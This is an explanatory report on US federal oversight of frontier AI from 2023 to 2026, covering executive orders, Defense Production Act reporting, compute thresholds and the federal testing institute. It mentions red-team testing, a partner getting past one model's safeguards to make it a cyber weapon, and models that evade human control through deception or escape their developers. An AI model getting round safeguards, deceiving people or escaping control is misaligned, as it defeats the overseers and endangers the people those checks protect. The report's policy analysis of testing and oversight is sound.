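# US Executive-Branch Oversight of Frontier AI: Orders, Agencies and the Federal AI Safety Institute, 2023–2026

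## What an executive order can require, and which agencies oversee AI

Most federal oversight of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States has come from the executive branch, meaning the president and the agencies that report to the president. Since 2023, Joe Biden and then Donald Trump have issued orders and memoranda on the security risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Federal officials have also signed agreements with the companies that build these models. A small body in the Commerce Department tests the models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The legal instrument officials use determines what they can require of an AI company.

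### Executive orders

An executive order is a signed, written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but the practice is settled. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a briefing for Congress, traces it to George Washington, who asked the heads of his departments to account for their affairs.

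An executive order has legal force only if Article II of the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the power to issue it. Telling agencies how to use powers they already hold rarely raises a legal problem, but a president who wants to impose a duty on private companies generally needs a statute authorizing it. One such statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry, and collect information from it, for national defense. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 to require AI developers to report to the government.

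The leading case on whether a president can act without a statute arose during the Korean War, when President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not halt production. The companies sued, and in 1952 the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. According to Richards, the test treats the president's power as greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. Truman's order did badly on this test because Congress had already provided ways to seize a plant and he had used none of them. An order requiring AI developers to obtain a federal license, with no statute behind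 it, would at best fall into the uncertain category, where Congress has been silent.

An executive order also provides no money. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which deals with early government access to frontier models, applies only so far as Congress has provided funds, according to the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump told the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, but Treasury had made no specific request for 2027 money to run it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Congress can deliberately deny an order funding. As late as 2009, it still barred the government from spending money on a legal unit that Franklin Roosevelt had provided for in a 1943 order.

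Under another closing provision of Executive Order 14409, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A hospital that wants early access to a model cannot sue under the order, and neither can a company that thinks officials handled its secrets carelessly. Either might still have a case if an agency broke a statute while carrying out the order. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must act, lets courts review what agencies do, though it does not let them directly review the president's own actions.

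An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or a president revokes it, which takes only a signature. Richards gives the example of an April 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in 2009. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, about 15 months after it was signed. If Congress writes an order's terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia, a president can no longer revoke them by signing another order.

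### Memoranda, rules, directives, agreements and statutes

A national security memorandum has the same legal force as an executive order. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) settled this for the executive branch, concluding that legal force depends on the substance of the president's decision, not on what the document is called, and that the decision remains in effect after a change of president. The publication rules differ, however. The government must print executive orders in the Federal Register, its official daily journal, unless they concern only federal agencies and staff or lack general legal effect. It prints a memorandum only if the president decides that it has general legal effect. Trump issued a memorandum on AI, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, three days after Executive Order 14409.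 It directed the national security agencies to work with industry so that agency staff could use the most advanced models.

An agency rule, or regulation, can bind companies and the public as firmly as a statute if Congress gave the agency power to make it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments (usually for at least 30 days), considers them, publishes a final version with its reasons, and then waits at least 30 more days before the rule takes effect. A court can strike down the rule if the agency acted arbitrarily or exceeded the power Congress gave it. Repealing a rule requires the same steps, so a new president usually cannot do it quickly.

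In November 2026 CAISSI asked for public comments on a draft, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that now replaces AI in some federal documents, and "uplift" is the extra ability a model gives someone attempting a harmful task. Such best practices are advice that companies can legally ignore, and a request for public comment does not by itself make a document a rule.

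A binding operational directive is compulsory for federal agencies but cannot require anything of an AI developer. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) describes it as a "compulsory direction to an agency" for protecting federal information and systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues these directives to civilian agencies. They do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems, according to CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives*. Directive 26-04, for example, required civilian agencies to prioritize security updates by risk, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

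CAISI's testing has relied on voluntary agreements, and no law penalizes a company for declining to sign one. The Congressional Research Service noted that the early agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, did not cover other frontier developers or provide for telling the public about the tests.

A statute binds companies, agencies and the president, within the limits of the Constitution. Only Congress can repeal it, so it is the most durable of these instruments, but it is also the hardest to obtain.

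### The agencies

The Commerce Department has two different roles. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a science agency that develops measurements and standards and houses the testing body. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page the agency revised in September 2026, lists its work in the field as research, testing, standards and guidelines, and helping others apply them. NIST does not license products. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls and can forbid a company to send a controlled technology abroad without a license.

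The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Department of Defense's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Since September 2025, the Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War, which the Congressional Research Service calls a "secondary designation". "Secretary of War" in the order means the Secretary of Defense.

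CISA defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and water utilities, defend theirs. Treasury deals with banks, which are also critical infrastructure, and enforces financial sanctions. Trump assigned Treasury to lead the clearinghouse, through which the government and companies are to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

Two White House offices coordinate the other agencies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science and leads programs that span departments. One is the Genesis Mission, which NIST describes as an effort to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates cybersecurity policy across agencies.

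The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer-protection and competition law. It can investigate and sue an AI company for deceiving customers, including about a product's safety. It is not a testing laboratory, and Executive Order 14409 gives it no task.

### Testing a model and stopping one

In pre-deployment testing, someone outside the company evaluates a model before its release. A tester might ask the model to find a weakness in software and write a program that exploits it, then score how often the model succeeds and how much human help it needs.

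Testers often need a different version of a model from the one the public uses. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal does not show whether the model could help someone who got around the safeguards. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement about agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is necessary for some questions. For example, a good test of whether a model could help with a secret attack method has to use classified information about that method, so the people who run it need security clearances.

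Testers also need enough computing power and time. A model may fail a task nine times and succeed on the tenth, so testers need many runs, and a long task can take hours per run. Executive Order 14409 provides for government access of up to 30 days before a company gives a covered model to other "trusted partners", the outside organizations that receive it ahead of general release. The Congressional Research Service warned that this review might be too short to find the risks. Weak access and short deadlines cause testers to miss abilities that a model has far more often than to find abilities that it lacks.

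Testing a model does not give the tester power over its release. In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which covers frontier models, Trump specified that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This limit applies only to that section, and elsewhere in the order he left agencies' statutory powers intact.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from two models already in use, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, described this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. By his account, the government argued that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that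 made the model usable as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

The letter showed that the government could get a model withdrawn within hours, but it is much less certain that the law allowed this. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible, at least for some of what Commerce might be trying to control. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but someone who questions a model never sees its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Commerce might answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the replies. The essay doubted that argument too, because the same rules do not count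 handing over a finished program as such a release, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Suppose government testers find that a company's newly finished model can break into a water utility's control system without human help. Under a voluntary scheme, the testers tell the company, which may fix the model, delay it, give it only to organizations that defend such systems, or release it on schedule. Officials can argue with the company, warn the utilities, and look for another statute that applies, as Commerce did in June. If the company had never offered the model for testing, officials might not know it had this capability.

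Under a licensing scheme, Congress would make it illegal to release such a model without a license. The same test result would lead the agency to refuse the license, and the company would have to withhold the model until it fixed the problem or won in court. If it released the model anyway, it would face the penalties in the statute. The agency could also block a harmless model, by mistake or to punish a company out of favor. Rozenshtein quotes an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published days before the Commerce letter. In it, Amodei asked for both a government power to block dangerous models and "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

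## October 2023 to January 2025: mandatory reporting and the first AI Safety Institute

### The voluntary commitments of 2023

Biden's first step on frontier models was a set of voluntary commitments with no legal force. He announced on 21 July 2023 that seven companies had accepted them. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a database copy of the official fact sheet, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

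The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the eight commitments in full. The most important was a promise to "red-team" new models, which means having people attack a model to find its dangerous abilities and the gaps in its safeguards. Companies were to use their own staff and outside experts to check whether a model made biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, and whether it could find and exploit software flaws, control physical equipment or copy itself. They also promised to restrict staff access to unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish a report on each significant new model. The other commitments covered information sharing, labels for AI-generated sound and images, research on harms such as bias, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

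Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Those commitments therefore required no new tests of GPT-4 and did not cover a new model that merely equaled it. The text did not specify who would judge whether a model was more powerful. The clause on information sharing was looser still, since companies agreed to "work toward" sharing and to set up or join a forum for it. A company could comply without giving officials any unpublished information.

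The commitments also did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) pointed out the day they were announced. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Administration officials also described them as "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

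### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It ran to more than 100 pages and covered security, workers, privacy, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. In section 4.2, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting requirements on frontier developers within 90 days under the Defense Production Act.

The duties applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to develop them. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) reproduces the definition, which covers models that are trained on broad data, generally without human labels, have at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), and work across many kinds of task. Such a model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy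 to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block those uses, so a company could not argue that training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents meant it was no longer dual-use.

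According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report on:

- current and planned training, including the physical and digital security around it
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them from theft
- the results of red-team tests and the steps taken in response.

NIST was to write guidance on how to run those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication.

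Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of any tests they ran, but it did not require them to run tests. A company that had never checked whether its model could help with biological weapons therefore had no result to report. The section also gave the government no power to delay or refuse a release, so a developer could report that its model was dangerous and still release it the next day without breaching the section.

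Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover foreign users of American computers. The act gives a president wide economic powers during a declared national emergency, and Biden relied on an existing emergency over foreign hacking. He told Commerce to propose regulations that would require companies renting out computing power to tell the department when a foreign customer used it to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. The requirement could not bind cloud companies until Commerce had finished a rule.

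### The thresholds, with an example

The order covered planned models, which could not yet be tested, as well as finished ones. Biden therefore set interim thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. They were to apply until Commerce defined its own. Developers had to report a general model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

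A common estimate of training operations is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer does roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction, then about four more to calculate how the parameter should change.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

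6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so the developer had nothing to report. Now take 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This developer had to report. The smaller model, with 400 billion parameters, would also have crossed the reporting threshold if its developer had increased the training data to about 42 trillion tokens. The threshold for biology models was much lower, at 10^23 operations, which a model with 10 billion parameters would reach at about 1.7 trillion tokens.

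A separate threshold applied to computing clusters, the groups of linked machines on which developers train models. Owners had to report a cluster's existence, location and total computing power if it was in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of it, the same job would take 29 days, so the threshold covered clusters that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month.

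### The January 2024 survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Defense Production Act makes the answers confidential unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defense.

A single survey would soon be out of date, and on 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule that would have made reporting permanent. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run or cluster purchase above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. A developer expecting to begin the 1.2 × 10^26 run in August, for example, would have to give notice by 15 April. The bureau would then send questions,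 and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to reply to any request for clarification. Once the company had nothing further to report, it would have to confirm that for seven quarters.

The proposed thresholds differed from those in the order in a few places:

| What triggers a report | Executive Order 14110 (interim) | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
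| General model | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster: speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Computing cluster: network links | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Computing cluster: location | A single data center | No such condition |

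The bureau's proposal also specified how to count operations. Computer chips often combine a multiplication and an addition in one "multiply-accumulate" step, which the proposal counted as two operations. If each step had counted as one, the larger model in the example would have come to 6 × 10^25 operations, and its developer would have had no duty to report. The proposal's definition of "training" included fine-tuning after the main run, such as adjusting a model according to people's ratings of its answers.

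The proposed rule let officials add questions on topics beyond those in the order. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, considered this breadth one of the rule's main strengths. Bullock (2024) argued in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that the government would need practice in deciding what to ask and interpreting the answers before it could run any more ambitious system.

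The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and Commerce had not issued a final version when Biden left office. After revoking Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, Trump told his advisers to review every regulation, order and other action taken under it, according to the Federal Register (2025). The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but it did not repeal the Defense Production Act or the 2012 order that delegated the president's powers under the Act to Commerce, so a later secretary could in principle send AI developers another survey.

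### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Several prominent Republican officials claimed that Biden had no lawful basis for the reporting duty. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued in its comment on the proposed rule that the Act is an emergency statute, so a president should not use it outside emergencies for purposes with no direct link to defense production. Past practice gives this some support. Officials had mostly used section 705 of the Act, which covers information gathering, for one-off studies of industries that matter to defense, including a 1994 study of artificial intelligence, whereas the proposed rule had no end date. After signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, George H. W. Bush had also complained that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

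Bullock based his reply on the statute's wording. Section 705 lets the president obtain information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer the Act, and nothing in it limits officials to a single survey. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes well outside weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. If he is right that Congress authorized the reports, the order belongs in the category of Justice Jackson's test where presidential power is strongest.

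The wording favors Bullock on whether officials may ask companies questions repeatedly, but it is less clear that all of these questions served the purposes of the Act. The bureau (BIS) first argued that defense contractors already put AI into aircraft, signals equipment and security software and would soon want the most capable models. The government therefore needed to know whether American companies were building enough of these models, and whether the models were reliable and secure. That much is an ordinary study of industrial supply. But the bureau added that adversaries might use the same models to make weapons, so officials also needed to know what dangerous abilities developers had found. By that reasoning, almost any hazardous product would be a matter of industrial preparedness. In its public announcement, BIS described the reports as vital for ensuring that models met "stringent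 standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like safety regulation than a supply study.

No court settled the matter. The likely plaintiffs were the AI developers, and those that commented on the rule did not object to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of every quarter, more time to answer, and careful handling of sensitive information. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Bullock expected some amended version of the rule to survive unless the next administration scrapped it.

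### Whether computing power was the right measure

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objected that thresholds based on computing power could miss highly capable models. Omaar also warned that the rule could burden open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and alter.

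The first objection is strong, because better data or training methods can give a model the same ability with fewer operations. The order's own definition of a dual-use model depended on what the model could do, but the interim trigger did not account for capability. Developers had to report a harmless model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not one trained with 9 × 10^25 that could write working cyberattacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls three assumptions behind such thresholds problematic: that someone can reliably measure or report the operations, that the number separates high-risk systems from safer ones, and that it will continue to do so as the field advances.

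Supporters mostly conceded that the compute thresholds were imprecise. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes them as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". A developer can apply the formula before training begins, and a company whose harmless model exceeded the threshold only had to answer a questionnaire, so such errors did little harm. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold was more serious, and officials could reduce that risk only by lowering the threshold or adding another test. The order told Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly.

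At first, the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was above nearly every model on the market. *Defending Compute Thresholds* found no known model over it in early 2025. By April that year, two publicly available models were above it and about 30 were above 10^25, according to estimates cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). These counts omit planned and private models, which the survey could cover. The same paper's median forecast was 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 45 to 148, so a fixed threshold would eventually have covered far more than a handful of developers.

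Omaar's second objection, about the burden, was weaker in 2024. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well resourced, and that responding would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, much less than a full-time employee works in a year. But the duty also legally applied to universities and individuals, so the objection might have become stronger as computing became cheaper. The seven-day deadline for clarifications was a more immediate problem for a company that had to gather technical details from several teams.

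A company that ignored the rule would have risked civil and criminal penalties, as Bullock noted, whereas breaking the voluntary 2023 commitments risked only embarrassment. But the bureau would have relied largely on companies' written answers. Although the Defense Production Act allows officials to inspect premises and take sworn testimony, the proposal described only notices, questions and answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the order proved such reporting workable, but adds that nobody had tested its accuracy against a company trying to deceive. The claim that it was proved workable seems generous, since companies had answered only one survey and quarterly reporting had not begun.

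### The US AI Safety Institute

The reporting scheme gave officials documents from developers but no access to the models. The US AI Safety Institute took on the job of testing them. The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, while Vice President Kamala Harris was in Britain for an international summit on AI safety. The order does not mention the institute, and Congress had passed no law to create it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo could place it inside NIST because Congress had already assigned that agency to research AI and develop standards for it. Without a law of its own, the institute was quick to set up, but a later secretary could rename, reassign or close it just as quickly.

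The Bureau of Industry and Security could require developers to answer written questions under the Defense Production Act, but the AI Safety Institute, also in the Commerce Department, could only request access to developers' models.

Raimondo named the AI Safety Institute's first leaders in February 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on economic policy in the Biden White House, became director, and Elham Tabassi of NIST became chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded a nonprofit that studies AI risks, joined in April as head of AI safety. A consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups advised the institute on standards and testing methods.

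Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute for the 2024 fiscal year. The White House put total federal spending on AI research and development at nearly $3 billion a year, about 300 times as much. A developer could spend more than the institute's budget on one training run.

Some of the institute's early work came from Biden's order, which gave NIST 270 days to write guidance for developers. In July 2024 the institute published draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of dual-use models and asked for comments. At the same time, NIST published final documents on the risks of generative AI and on secure software development. The order also told the Department of Energy to build tools for testing nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and by then the department was using its test facilities to evaluate models. The White House reported that agencies had finished every task due within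 270 days on schedule, but its account counted completed documents and programs and did not measure whether any model had become safer.

On 29 August 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it its first formal access to company models. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would also work with the companies on research into measuring dangerous abilities and reducing the risks, and it planned to join its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to them. It published the first results from this testing before the end of the year.

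On 24 October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that gave the institute a defined role for the first time. It became the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing before and after release. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, it was to run preliminary tests on at least two frontier models before their public release. The tests were to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models that could. The institute was to share its findings, and any fixes it thought necessary, with the developer and with national security officials.

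Biden left some AI testing to agencies that could handle classified information. The NSA was to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, and the Department of Energy was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks.

To bring this expertise together, the institute announced in November 2024 that it would chair an interagency group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The first members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share technical knowledge, develop new tests, and run joint exercises on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Like the agreements, the task force depended on cooperation, because the institute could convene other agencies but had no authority to order them to lend staff or facilities.

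The 180-day deadline in the memorandum fell on 22 April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

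## January 2025 to March 2026: the order revoked, the institute renamed and state laws challenged

### What ended in January 2025 and what survived

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 in one line of Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders. The line is section 2(ggg), according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, a legal database page that reprints several of the AI orders.

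The immediate effect on companies was small because Commerce had not finished its rules on developers' reports and cloud companies' foreign customers. Trump also froze new regulations that day, so neither rule could go forward until his officials had reviewed it, as *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?* explained. Its publisher, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, expected finished work, such as NIST's guidance on generative AI, to stay in use. The revocation mainly ended the government's instruction to keep collecting reports from developers.

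The AI Safety Institute and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the revocation of Biden's order because neither depended on it. More than 45 companies and groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had asked the previous Congress to establish the institute in law, but Congress did not. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead that campaign, guessed in January that the institute would at least get a new name stressing innovation and American leadership.

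Biden issued NSM-25, his national security memorandum of October 2024, to carry out section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. This memorandum too remained in force after the order was revoked, so the institute formally kept the testing role and the April 2025 deadline that Biden had given it.

Trump did not replace the memorandum until 5 June 2026, more than 16 months into his term. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called it outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC objected that the new memorandum gave agencies little guidance on protecting civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, which Biden's had stressed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave no task to the Commerce Department, which houses the testing body.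 He told defense and intelligence officials, including the director of the NSA, to write standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

### Executive Order 14179

On 23 January 2025, three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order made it federal policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

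Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind, as far as the law allowed, any actions taken under Biden's order that a review by Trump's advisers found to be obstacles to that policy. An agency that could not do so at once was to grant any available exemptions in the meantime. Trump also gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending and operations, 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The memorandum on use had restricted systems that affect people's rights or safety. Finally, he asked for an action plan within 180 days.

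The order contains no thresholds, tests or reporting duties, and it does not treat frontier models separately from other AI. But the new policy's stated aims included national security, so officials could keep testing models for dangerous abilities if they justified the work as security rather than regulation, as Commerce did in June.

### From safety institute to standards center

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists all of the center's tasks and uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

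The table compares that list with the institute's work under Biden, most of which came from the October 2024 memorandum and the agreements with companies.

| | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with developers | Government's main contact for voluntary testing | Industry's main contact for testing and joint research |
| Dangers to test for | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious acts by a model on its own, automated development of dangerous models | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
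| After a test | Share findings and any necessary fixes with the developer | No stated duty to recommend fixes |
| Foreign models | No comparable task | Compare them with American models and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Joint work with its British counterpart on safety improvements | Resist foreign rules that burden American technology, and seek US dominance of international standards |

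CAISI continued much of its predecessor's practical work. It stayed inside NIST, relied on voluntary agreements, wrote guidelines, and worked with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security on test methods. Lutnick restricted its lead role to unclassified evaluations, in keeping with Biden's division of labor, though the agreements of May 2026 allowed testing in classified settings.

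Some of the omissions are harder to interpret. Lutnick did not mention models that act maliciously on their own or help to build other dangerous models. He introduced his examples with "such as", so these risks could still be included, but officials could dismiss the danger of a model escaping its developer's control as not yet demonstrable. He also dropped suggesting fixes to developers from CAISI's duties, but did not forbid it.

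The larger change was in the purpose of the testing. Under Biden, the institute mainly looked for dangers in American models to help reduce them. Lutnick added a second purpose, which was to compare American models with foreign ones and assess whether the foreign ones were safe to use. One body can do both, and many of the technical skills are the same, but the institute has to divide a small staff between them. A body charged with promoting an industry may also find it awkward to publish bad news about that industry's products.

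In explaining the new name, Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and would no longer limit innovators, but he also promised that commercial systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing the next day, found this somewhat contradictory, but thought the announcement confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards while moving the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". A month later, Carvao (2025) was more critical, describing the renaming as a turn from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness.

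Others saw mostly continuity. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as the same core mission under a new name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities while paying more attention to the potential of commercial AI. The task list supports this view of the day-to-day testing of American models. Carvao's July reading is more convincing on the international work, where the center went from developing safety improvements with an ally to opposing other governments' rules.

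### What the AI Action Plan asked of CAISI

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, after more than 10,000 public comments. The plan is a set of 103 recommendations to agencies and has no legal force over companies. CAISI appears in 17 of them, two of which are word-for-word the same, in the text that AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. Officials wanted the center to:

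- lead tests of American frontier models, in partnership with their developers, for cyber risks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and keep those tests up to date
- evaluate rival countries' models for their abilities, backdoors and foreign influence, and Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points
- help write guidelines for agencies that want to run their own evaluations, and hold meetings on methods at least twice a year
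- support research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), on control and on resistance to attack, and help run a hackathon for academics to probe AI systems
- help write standards for high-security data centers, for responding to AI incidents and for the intelligence agencies' own AI systems
- help developers guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, share threat information with operators of critical infrastructure, and advise agencies dealing with an incident
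- help collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects
- recruit leading AI researchers.

The AI Action Plan's section on national security risks resembles the reasoning behind the original institute. Its drafters accepted that the most powerful systems might soon pose new dangers, and argued that American models would show what adversaries would have later. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, listed the section first among the parts he was excited about. IAPS, a think tank working on AI security, also backed evaluations led by CAISI in *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*. Both cared about catastrophic risks, and the plan gave them more than Lutnick's statement had. However, it did not bring back mandatory reports from developers, and the law firm Steptoe pointed out that CAISI could not issue regulations. Steptoe thought that CAISI's findings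 might still lead other agencies to regulate, because the plan's drafters wanted regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law.

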